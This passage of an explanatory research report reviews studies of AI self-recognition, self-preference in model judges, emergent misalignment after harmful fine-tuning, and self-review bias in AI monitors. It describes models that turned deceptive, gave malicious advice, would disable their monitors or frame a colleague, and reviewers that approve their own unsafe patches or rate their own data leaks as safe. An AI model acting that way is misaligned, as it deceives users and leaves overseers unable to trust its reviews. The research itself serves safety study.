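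Arena ratings control for quality imperfectly because they average over many kinds of question, so a model may write better code or summaries than its rating suggests. But the error would have to be large to explain the best results. At 15 percentage points of accuracy per 100 rating points, the ratings would have to understate Opus's quality by almost 150 points to explain its 72% accuracy. The lowest- and highest-rated models in the study were 242 points apart.

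Length is a more serious concern. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for it, and Ackerman and Panickssery had already found that a model's apparent ability to recognise its own text shrank or disappeared when the texts were equally long. St. Amand and colleagues also ran an analysis restricted to pairs of models whose ratings were within 20 points of each other. Some models still beat chance, but few comparisons remained and many were between models from the same developer. The results are good evidence that some models can pick out their own text from a pair by something other than general quality, but this could be a distinctive style or just a typical length.

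Neither Bai and colleagues nor St. Amand and colleagues tested any model released after 2025. Higher-rated models were better at picking their own text from a pair, but this relationship nearly disappeared among models with similar ratings. So newer models may do well at this task mainly because they write better than the models they are compared with, and an overseer would have to test each one in the format it will be used in.

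### Clues that models leave unused

A model's internal activity can show more clearly than its answers whether it wrote a text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes an experiment with 8,192 news articles in which probes of this activity could separate a model's own summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short.

Distinguishing one model's output from another's is harder, but there are signs that models can do this too. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that five chat models were each less uncertain about the next word, as measured by the entropy of their predictions, when processing their own answers than when processing any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. In models with about 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower, which is equivalent to choosing among 10 to 33% fewer equally likely words.

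Models don't necessarily use clues such as predictability when asked who wrote a text. In all four datasets that Ackerman and Panickssery used, Llama 3 8B's own writing was more predictable to it than human writing, but its answers about authorship had little or no correlation with predictability. In most cases, it would have been more accurate if it had chosen the more predictable text as its own.

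Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the model's internal activity that affected whether it attributed a text to itself. They calculated this direction by averaging the difference in activity between the model's own text and the human text across 290 pairs that the model had attributed correctly. Adding it to the middle layers made the model attribute almost any text to itself, and subtracting it made the model deny writing almost any text, regardless of who had written it.

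Models may use a separate mechanism to recognise text they have only just produced. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that check whether an output matches what they had earlier intended to write, and suggests that this might explain some self-recognition. Such a check could help a model notice that someone had inserted words into its current answer, but it would be much less useful in a new session where the model reviews code it wrote last week.

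Fine-tuning tests more directly whether models could use these clues. St. Amand and colleagues trained three smaller models to answer recognition questions, using about 80 examples from each kind of writing in the training set. Training in one format generally helped in others. In each pair format, Qwen 3 30B gained an average of at least 50 points after training on a different format, but GPT-OSS 20B gained at most seven points in the formats it had not trained on.

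Results were less consistent across kinds of writing. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 54 points on sensitive questions but did not improve on code, while Qwen improved by 33 points on code and got 28 points worse on sensitive questions. Even so, these models learned a good deal about recognising their own text without architectural changes or persistent memory. This counts against Bai and colleagues' suggestion that self-recognition may need new mechanisms, at least when a model only has to tell its own text from one other model's. St. Amand and colleagues did not match the texts for quality or length, so the models may have learned to look for fairly simple clues.

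### When a preference is a bias

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Panickssery and colleagues therefore asked people to compare summaries by the three models. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4's average preference for its own summaries was 0.71 on the BBC articles and 0.91 on the others. These figures are only roughly comparable, because GPT-4 also judged its summaries against human ones, but GPT-4 seems to have favoured its own summaries more than their quality justified.

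Panickssery and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts on each other. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same 100 pairs of summaries, and each prefers its own in 60. In at least 20 pairs, both models must have preferred their own summary, and they cannot both be right. The study found pairs of models whose rates of preferring their own text added up to more than 100%. This is evidence that at least one model in each pair was biased, but it does not show which one or why.

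Three things could explain a correlation between recognition and self-preference. A judge model might recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. It might instead favour a familiar style and then attribute the text to itself because the text seems good. Or a third factor, such as length, might influence both the attribution and the preference.

The second explanation also affects how to read the results of St. Amand and colleagues, who controlled for quality as people rate it. The quality heuristic depends instead on how good a text seems to the model. If Opus likes its own style more than people do, it will claim its own text more often than people's ratings predict, even if it doesn't know what its own writing looks like. In the pair tests, the share of text a model correctly recognised explained 61 to 89% of the variation in the share of its own text it preferred, depending on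 the kind of writing. We would expect this if models often answered both questions in the same way.

### What happens when recognition changes

Panickssery and colleagues tried to influence the models' preferences by labelling each summary with its author. GPT-4's average preference score for its own summaries of BBC articles was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels, so after the swap it tended to prefer the summary labelled as its own. On the other articles, swapping the labels lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89, and it hardly affected Llama 2 on either set. A belief about authorship can therefore change a judge's preference, but does not always do so. Labels supply that belief directly, much as the conversation does in self-attribution bias, so this experiment does not show that GPT-4 relies on recognition when there are no labels.

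The fine-tuning experiments come closer to testing recognition itself. St. Amand and colleagues trained their three models to recognise their own text, then used them as judges on AlpacaEval, a standard test with 805 instructions. Each judge ranked several models' answers, including those its own untrained version had written. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on other formats or other kinds of writing mostly had weaker effects.

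By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training. But when it only had to choose the better of two answers, it picked its own more often than before. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that the smallest model may have had trouble applying what it had learned to ranking, or that the result may be noise.

St. Amand and colleagues then trained two models to claim another model's text as their own. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen's text and, when judging, ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen learned to claim text from the larger GPT-OSS 120B and ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. The researchers argue that the training would not have redirected the models' preferences this way if it had only sharpened their general sense of style.

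That argument rules out one alternative explanation, but another remains. The training repeatedly rewarded a model for choosing a particular style from a pair of texts, so the model may have learned to choose that style whenever it was asked to pick between two texts, whether or not the question was about authorship. The effect was largest when the training format was closest to the judging task, as one would expect if the model had learned such a habit.

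An older result also suggests that training a model to make one kind of comparison can affect how it makes others. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two summaries. When they trained it on CNN and Daily Mail articles, its recognition score on those articles fell from 0.48 to 0.17, and its preference for its own summaries fell from 0.43 to 0.19. They say the control models follow the same trend as the models trained on recognition, and treat this as a sign that fine-tuning did not distort the result. But it also shows that recognition and preference can move together when the training has nothing to do with recognition.

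A stricter test would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of texts. One copy would learn to choose its own text when asked "Which of these did you write?", and the other would learn to choose the same texts when asked a neutral question, such as "Which of these is type A?" If both copies then favoured their own text equally when judging, the idea of authorship would be adding nothing to the preference. If the first copy showed a clearly stronger preference, that would be good evidence that recognition matters in its own right.

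### How much recognition can explain

Bai and colleagues deny that recognition is the main source of self-preference. A model has to recognise its own text before it can prefer it for being its own, and they found no reliable recognition. They think judges are more likely responding to stylistic patterns that became familiar during training.

Their reasoning holds for a model that can't recognise its own text, but their experiment doesn't establish which models can't. It used single texts, while many judges compare pairs, and Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in that format. The better argument for their view is that self-preference doesn't require recognition. Under Panickssery and colleagues' definitions, a model can prefer text it wrote without recognising it as its own. Familiar style could account for all of a model's self-preference, even if the model never identifies who wrote the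 text.

Evidence suggests that training a model to recognise its own text can make it favour that text more, at least in GPT-3.5, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 30B. It is uncertain whether this happens because the model recognises itself or because it has learned to choose a style. The experiments also do not measure how much of the self-preference in a judge without this training comes from recognition, so Bai and colleagues could still be right about most judges.

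The practical risk exists even if the mechanism is unsettled. St. Amand and colleagues warn that models might acquire this kind of bias by accident during training on related tasks. A developer who trained the payment agent to recognise its own code, perhaps to make it more accountable, would have to check whether the training had also made it a more lenient reviewer of that code or affected its alignment.

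The explanation matters more when a company chooses a remedy. Removing names and labels stops a judge from relying on what it has been told about authorship, but leaves the text's style unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues suggest paraphrasing a model's text to see whether its preference weakens when recognition becomes harder. But paraphrasing also removes the familiar style, so the preference could weaken under either explanation. That ambiguity may not matter to a company that only wants a fairer judge, as long as the paraphrase preserves the differences in quality that the judge is supposed to assess.

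## Does a stable identity help keep a model aligned?

Research on emergent misalignment provides evidence that training a model to recognise its own text can affect its behaviour on tasks that have nothing to do with authorship. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling users about the flaws. The model then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code.

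Training on risky financial advice can do the same. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on such advice, then asked it 350 questions on subjects such as discrimination and dangerous activities. They collected ten answers to each question, and at least one was harmful for about 90% of the questions.

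Researchers disagree about what the training changes. One explanation is that it gives the model a coherent bad character. Language models learn from text to imitate many characters, and later training makes them play a helpful assistant. Recommending reckless investments fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, so a model trained to do so may start playing the malicious character in every context.

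The identity-destabilisation hypothesis is that harmful training destabilises a model's self-model without putting anything coherent in its place. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*. If they are right, training a model to recognise its own work might help protect its alignment.

### What harmful training does to identity

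Tagade and colleagues worked with GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Seed-OSS 36B, and repeated their main training runs with five random seeds. Their harmful datasets contained risky financial advice, bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences. Training on the aesthetic preferences also causes emergent misalignment, even though they sound harmless. A November 2026 revision of the paper adds insecure code. The results for GPT-4.1 cover only the aesthetic preferences and the code.

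Before the harmful training, all three models gave their correct name whenever the researchers asked "Who are you?", and their answers were so alike that they formed only one or two groups. Afterwards the answers usually fragmented:

| Model | Harmful training | Answers with the right name | Distinct groups in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Aesthetic preferences | 2% | 73 |
| Qwen | Aesthetic preferences | 57% | 67 |
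| Qwen | Financial advice | 40% | 62 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | 95% | 10 |
| Seed | Aesthetic preferences | 1% | 86 |
| Seed | Financial advice | 32% | 60 |
| Seed | Medical advice | 37% | 44 |

These figures are averages over three seeds. GPT-4.1 was an exception when the harmful data was insecure code, because its stated identity stayed intact.

Some of this fragmentation may have little to do with identity. After the aesthetic training, GPT-4.1 answered "Who are you?" by saying it loved kazoo orchestras or Minions in tuxedos. It may simply have learned from its training examples to answer any question with an odd preference.

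That can't so easily explain why the models' ability to pick their own news summary from a pair fell to about chance, since nothing in the harmful data involved summaries or authorship. This second result is better evidence that harmful training disturbs something about the self-model. However, the amount of fragmentation did not closely follow the amount of misalignment, which weakens the claim that one causes the other. Tagade and colleagues suggest that misalignment might appear only once fragmentation passes some threshold.

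### Reversing misalignment

To reverse the misalignment, Tagade and colleagues gave each misaligned model a second round of fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. In the recognition treatment, each example showed a news article with two summaries, one by the model and one by Claude 2.1, and the model had to pick its own. Three other treatments used correct financial advice, correct medical advice and general knowledge questions.

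They measured misalignment as the average of four scores. The first was the error rate on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The second was the share of harmful answers to eight open-ended questions. The other two came from written scenarios that tested whether a model would disable the systems monitoring it or frame a human colleague.

On GPT-4.1, the aesthetic training had raised the average from 0.03 to 0.49. All four treatments brought it down to between 0.05 and 0.08, so recognition training had no special advantage. Most of what remained after recognition training came from TruthfulQA, where the error rate of 0.25 contributes about 0.06 to the average. The other three scores together contribute at most 0.02.

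On Qwen, recognition training was the least effective of the four treatments, and training on correct advice was the most effective. On Seed, recognition training worked better than training on general knowledge for all three harmful datasets, but still not as well as training on correct advice. OpenAI had already found that a little further fine-tuning could reverse emergent misalignment, even with data unrelated to the harmful examples.

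Tagade and colleagues propose that a treatment works by restoring an ability that the harmful training damaged. They tested this on Qwen with a fifth treatment, counting the words in a summary. The aesthetic data had badly damaged Qwen's word counting, the financial data had damaged it slightly, and the medical data had improved it. This treatment reduced the misalignment caused by the aesthetic and financial data but had no effect on the misalignment caused by the medical data.

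This prediction could have failed, but it rests on three cases, and the financial one fits poorly because a small loss of ability accompanied a large reversal. Tagade and colleagues suggest that word counting may have restored other abilities too. That possibility makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any successful treatment might have restored an ability that nobody measured.

Another possibility is that new training makes a model forget the harmful training. Tennant, Timm and colleagues reversed misalignment by training on positive writing about AI, and a reader suggested that forgetting might explain the result and asked for a comparison with general text. Forgetting would explain why such different treatments all worked on GPT-4.1. It doesn't explain why training on word counting had no effect after training on bad medical advice, unless some kinds of training cause much more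 forgetting than others.

### Preventing misalignment

Prevention is a better test of the identity hypothesis because the harmful training comes last, so no later training can make the model forget it. When used for prevention, all four treatments lowered GPT-4.1's average misalignment, but only recognition training lowered each of the four scores. Training on correct financial or medical advice made the model less willing to disable monitoring but worse on TruthfulQA, while training on general knowledge questions made it more willing to disable monitoring but better on TruthfulQA.

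On the two open models, recognition training gave the lowest average misalignment in four of the six combinations of model and harmful dataset. Training on correct medical advice worked better than recognition training when Seed was later trained on risky financial advice. On Qwen, training on either correct financial or correct medical advice left the model more misaligned after the risky financial training than no treatment did. Recognition training never made misalignment substantially worse. Tagade and colleagues infer that it strengthens something general about the model's character, whereas factual advice can interact unpredictably with later training on the same subject.

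This kind of protection can be an artefact, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

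The treatments that Tagade and colleagues compared also differ in the length of their answers. A recognition answer is a single digit, while financial advice takes at least a few sentences, so the advantage of recognition over correct advice could partly reflect the form of the answers. The comparison with general knowledge questions is probably fairer, because those answers can be short too.

A model can also succeed at recognition training without learning much about itself. GPT-4.1's summaries were consistently longer than Claude 2.1's, so GPT-4.1 could pass by choosing the longer one. This is less of a worry for the open models, Qwen and Seed, because their misalignment barely changed when they were trained to choose the longer summary instead of their own.

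In early runs, which measured only TruthfulQA, recognition training protected GPT-4.1 and Qwen less when it used the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as the harmful training. If recognition training protected a model by strengthening its ordinary identity, using the same prompt should have helped. The recognition prompt may instead have created a separate identity, which the harmful training then became tied to.

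The November version adds a treatment that mixes the model's descriptions of itself into the harmful data. This protected GPT-4.1 from the aesthetic training better than mixing in ordinary harmless examples did. Tagade and colleagues predicted from the identity hypothesis that treatments aimed at the self-model would work less well against insecure code, which had left GPT-4.1's stated identity intact. The treatments did work less well, which supports the hypothesis, though the evidence comes from only two datasets and one model.

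Other training about the self has not protected models. Before giving Qwen harmful data, Weckauff and colleagues trained it on 600 examples in which an assistant claimed to be conscious while acknowledging it was an AI. The share of harmful answers hardly changed. So any protective effect probably depends on what a model learns about itself, and claims about inner experience don't seem to help.

### Training on random authorship labels

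If damage to self-recognition contributes to misalignment, further damage should make it worse. Tagade and colleagues repeated the recognition training with random labels, so that the "right" answer to "Which summary did you write?" was the model's own summary only half the time. Qwen and Seed became more misaligned than after harmful training alone, whether the random-label training came before or after the harmful training. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the GPT-4.1 models that had both kinds of training. Tagade and colleagues take this as a sign of severe misalignment, but the rejections don't measure how misaligned the models were or identify what caused the rejections.

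The result is the most direct evidence that confusion about identity can cause harm, but harmful training had already reduced self-recognition to about chance, so training on random labels afterwards could hardly reduce it further. Misalignment rose anyway. Either the summary test misses part of the damage to the self-model, or training on random labels does harm in some other way.

Training on random answers could, for example, teach a model that correct answers don't matter, which would raise its error rate on TruthfulQA whatever the training question was about. The missing control is a model trained on random answers to a question unrelated to authorship.

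Another experiment suggests that identity isn't always protective. Qwen's software automatically adds a system prompt that begins "You are Qwen" to training examples that lack one. When Tagade and colleagues removed this prompt during harmful training, misalignment fell for all three datasets, and by more than half for the one on financial advice. They conclude that harmful training depends on the model having a coherent character, so giving a model a clear identity also makes it more vulnerable to such training.

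A simpler explanation is that the model associated bad behaviour with whatever text accompanied it. The Qwen prompt was also used in testing, so a model that had seen it during harmful training would have been more likely to repeat the behaviour. Replacing the prompt with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, in both training and testing, would show whether mentioning identity matters.

### Does a coherent bad character explain it better?

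Weckauff and colleagues found signs of a coherent character in the same version of Qwen after the same kind of financial training. They showed it descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled. It chose the misaligned one in at least 96% of trials. When they paired one of its harmful answers with a harmless alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give, it picked the harmful one 99% of the time.

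This seems to contradict the fragmented answers in the table, but a model could lose its name and still have stable bad dispositions. The tests also measure different things. Because the alternative answers always differed in harmfulness, the model could choose correctly by knowing its tendencies, without recognising its style. "Identity" in this research covers a model's name, its ability to recognise its own text and its character, and harmful training may affect each differently.

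Whether a model's self-description matches its behaviour also depends on the training data. Qwen models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, produced many harmful answers but always chose the aligned description of themselves. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports self-assessments that mostly followed behaviour, so the mismatch isn't universal. Theories that attribute emergent misalignment to a single bad character or to a general loss of identity don't easily account for both patterns.

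*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) provides independent support for destabilisation. Costa and Vicente asked models from four families to play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and to rate moral statements from 0 to 5 in each role. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme ratings. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. When the models answered the same question repeatedly in the same role, their consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code.

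Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning in general. But the extra instability after harmful training appeared in every model family, and none showed a clear drop in general knowledge. Costa and Vicente propose that models lose some of their ability to keep characters distinct, and say this can happen alongside a shift towards a darker character. Their experiment concerns all the roles a model can play, so it is evidence for a broader destabilisation than a loss of self-recognition.

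OpenAI found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that corresponds to a misaligned character, and could raise or lower misalignment by steering the model along it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), strengthening a Llama feature linked to statements about the model's role as an assistant cut the rate of misaligned answers after training on bad medical data from 22.9% to 1.7%. But strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty in Gemma 2 was just as effective, lowering the rate from 27.5% to 1.3%. A sense of being the assistant may therefore be only one of several things that can restore good behaviour.

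Such results don't easily separate the theories. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) points out that a model can behave the same way whether it has drifted back towards its state before alignment training or a bad character in it has grown stronger. The interventions can also backfire. In an experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), steering a model away from the bad character during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, even though removing that character's direction from the activity of trained models lowered it.

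*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes emergent misalignment to the way fine-tuning usually generalises, without assuming that the model loses its identity or adopts a new character. In twelve settings, the more closely the original model's internal activity on a question resembled its activity on the harmful training data, the more likely the fine-tuned model was to answer that question badly. This explanation predicts which questions the model will answer badly, but does less to explain why self-recognition training before fine-tuning should help.

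### From a useful treatment to a necessary one

Even if recognition training protects models, it doesn't follow that an aligned model must recognise itself. Tagade and colleagues say their method's effectiveness does not depend on whether a model's ability to pick out its own summary shows genuine self-knowledge.

A stable stated identity is also not enough for alignment. GPT-4.1 kept its name after training on insecure code, yet in experiments by Costa and Vicente the same kind of training lowered its alignment score from 93 to 42 out of 100. The reversal experiments may already have produced models showing that a stable identity isn't necessary either. Correct medical advice made misaligned models behave well again, and researchers could check whether those models had also recovered the ability to pick out their own summaries. If they still did so only at chance, they would be aligned without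 self-recognition.

No independent team appears to have repeated the recognition treatment. The original experiments used two open models of 32 and 36 billion parameters and one commercial model from April 2025, all much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. In the scenarios about monitoring and framing a colleague, models answered questions about what they would do but had no tools to do it. A coding agent that can change files might behave differently.

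As with self-preference, a neutral question could isolate the role of authorship. Researchers could train four copies of one model on pairs of summaries matched for length. Two copies would be trained to answer "Which did you write?", and the other two to pick out the same summaries as "type A". For each question, one copy would get correct labels and the other random ones. All four would then receive the same harmful training.

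The evidence for the identity hypothesis would be much stronger if correct labels protected only the copy that answered questions about authorship. Comparing the copies given random labels would show whether confusion about authorship does more harm than confusion about an arbitrary category.

To test whether self-recognition is necessary for alignment, researchers would have to keep one copy of a model at chance on self-recognition throughout, give it the same alignment training as a copy with good self-recognition, and check whether each stays aligned through several kinds of later training. They would need many training runs, because even thousands of answers from one run are weak evidence of how the next will turn out. If the copy without self-recognition stayed aligned as often as the other, self-recognition would not be necessary for alignment in that model.

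## Does quality control fail when a model reviews its own work?

Companies already rely on models to review their own work, although researchers have not settled how a model's identity affects its behaviour. A coding agent may approve its own changes, and a writing tool may draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. An agent that can send email may rate the risk of forwarding a file and forward it only if the rating is low.

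These arrangements require different things of the model. Revising a draft helps only if the model can find a mistake it has just made and replace it with something better. An agent that approves changes has to score bad ones lower than good ones, and it has to judge its own work as strictly as anyone else's, because the company sets a single standard for approval. A risk rating is useful only if the model would rate the action the same way had someone else proposed it.

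Self-review therefore depends on noticing errors and on judging them by the same standard no matter who made them, and a reviewer can do one without the other. If the payment agent doesn't know that a charge can time out and still go through, it will miss the double charge in anyone's code. If it does know, it may object to the fault in an engineer's code but overlook it in its own.

### The same patch in two places

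In March 2026, Khullar and colleagues tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the same action differently depending on where it appeared. In the baseline, a user's message opened a fresh conversation by presenting the action, and the model rated it. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and the rating in one reply. Because the action stayed the same, a preference for a particular style could not explain a difference in ratings.

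Their main test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that come with test suites. They chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, had models write patches (proposed changes to the code), and ran the test suites to see which worked. The models then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. They scored these ratings by AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier for confidence scores, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one.

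In a fresh conversation, the reviewer's AUROC was 0.99, meaning it ranked about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 pairs in 100) when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Most of the loss came from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

Khullar and colleagues use the 0.99 in two comparisons, as the fresh-conversation score for code that the rater wrote in one and as the score for code that the rater did not write in the other. Their plot of these results shows only GPT-5's patches, rated by both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both the rater and the authorship therefore change in the second comparison, and Claude may just have been a better judge of those patches.

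The first comparison doesn't have this problem. GPT-5 rated its own broken patches higher when they appeared in its own turn than in a fresh conversation. Results for other pairs of models point the same way, since the shift was generally largest when a model rated its own patches.

In a second test, on security, the researchers planted comments in the code, written as if by its maintainers, that asked for something unsafe, such as a database query that an attacker could exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as the model's own work as when it was reviewed in a fresh conversation. Because the test included only unsafe patches, it doesn't show how often agents write such code.

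In simulated office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after leaking the document itself. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier abstract on the same bias, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after being forced to click it.

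The timing of the risk rating may therefore matter. In the baseline, the model rated a possible action, much as an agent would consider it before acting. It gave the lenient ratings after it had acted or at least written the action out. Asking for a risk rating before the agent commits to an action is probably safer than asking afterwards. However, Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and simple prompts, and did not test agents that work through many steps and summarise their own history as they go.

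### Leniency without recognition

Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself as the author, named another model or named nobody. The bias depended on the model having actually written the patch and on the patch appearing in its own earlier turn. It usually shrank or disappeared when another model's patch appeared in that turn, and the blog post *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* reports minimal leniency when a model's own patch appeared in a fresh conversation.

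Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. If they do, they may not be able to report it. In tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 almost never claimed a text as its own. St. Amand and colleagues placed single texts in the model's earlier turn, much as in the "previous turn" version here. The models for which they could adjust for text quality were close to chance at telling whether they had really written the texts. Yet models judge their own work leniently when it appears in that position.

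None of these studies ran both tests on the same patches, so the comparison is indirect, but it still undermines the argument that a model that can't identify its own work must judge it impartially. A model might respond to some property of its own text, such as predictability, without linking that property to a belief about who wrote it. A reader of the post suggested that part of the effect might also come from the steps leading up to the action, which a fresh conversation leaves out.

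The finding also affects how developers should test reviewers. They usually label each example in a fixed set as good or bad and reuse the set for every new reviewer. Other models or people wrote most of those examples, so the bias hardly appears. In the coding test, a reviewer judging another model's code scored 0.99 even when the code appeared in the reviewer's own earlier turn. A developer who relied on that score would expect the reviewer to order one pair in 100 wrongly, but the rate would be closer to ten in 100 when the reviewer judged its own code.

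Fixed examples can even suggest the opposite bias. Seven of the ten models judged essays they had not written more harshly, on average, when the essays were presented as their own. A reliable test has to use the reviewer's own recent work, in the format the company will use, with an independent way to tell which pieces are good.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases, and they think this may be because the exchange then looks less like the model's own.

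### Mistakes that a model corrects only for others

A model may also fail to start checking in the first place. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the model's unfinished reply, then let the model continue. Some errors were as simple as claiming that 1 + 1 is 3, and others were faulty steps in longer mathematics problems. The "blind spot" compares how often the model reached the right answer in the two cases:

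$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in its own reply})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

These models evidently knew enough to correct many of the errors, because adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning data, which mostly consists of polished answers. In several standard datasets, the typical example contained no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical examples in two datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples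 of reasoning cut its blind spot by 76%, which is further evidence that developers can train self-monitoring without changing a model's architecture.

The models had not made the inserted errors themselves, so the 64.5% does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in use. The two conditions also differ in more than who made the error, because a user who states a wrong answer invites a reply, whereas nothing in the other condition prompts the model to stop and check. Tsui also tested errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these were presented as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch many of the rest, so presenting errors as a user's can help models catch some of them, but probably not most.

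Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did better on errors in their own replies. The blind spot therefore mainly affects models that answer without reasoning first, and the leading systems of late 2026 generally do reason first. Self-attribution bias is harder to dismiss as a problem of older models, because it persisted in reasoning models. Training a model to say "wait" gets it to start checking its work, but it may still judge that work too leniently.

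### Wrong in the same places

Reviewers also fail because they don't know the right answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to. On the mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen 2.5 72B was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

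Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose it is right in 960 of 1,000 such comparisons, and it chooses its own answer in all 960 of those and in 34 of the 40 where it is wrong. Then it is right in 960 of the 994 cases where it chooses its own answer, or 97%, even though it also chooses its own answer in 85% of the cases where it is wrong. A company that looked only at the first figure would overrate the model as a reviewer.

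The 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that gets a problem wrong may find the same kind of wrong answer convincing from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap. When they re-ran Panickssery and colleagues' experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less inclined to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models.

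Some favouritism remained under this control. On factual questions, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better answer, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though this estimate comes from only 50 questions. The two studies also differ on whether reasoning before giving a verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges made fewer such mistakes when they reasoned first, but with the control in place Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning.

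Most of the harm in these experiments therefore came from gaps in knowledge that the writer and reviewer shared. If they are the same model, they share nearly all of these gaps, but even different models may share enough of them to make a second review much less valuable than it seems.

Suppose a piece of software contains 100 faults and two reviewers each miss 30 of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer will miss 30% of the faults the first one missed, leaving 9. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of those faults, 24 will remain. Its overall miss rate can still be 30% if it misses only 6 of the 70 faults the first reviewer found. Testing the reviewers separately would show the same miss rates in both cases, so it would give no reason to expect 24 remaining faults instead of 9.

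Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of this overlap called error consistency:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which both reviewers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example, both reviewers find 64 faults and both miss 24, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.88. Independent reviewers would both find 49 and both miss 9, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.58. That makes $k$ about 0.71, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and the probability it assigned to the alternatives.

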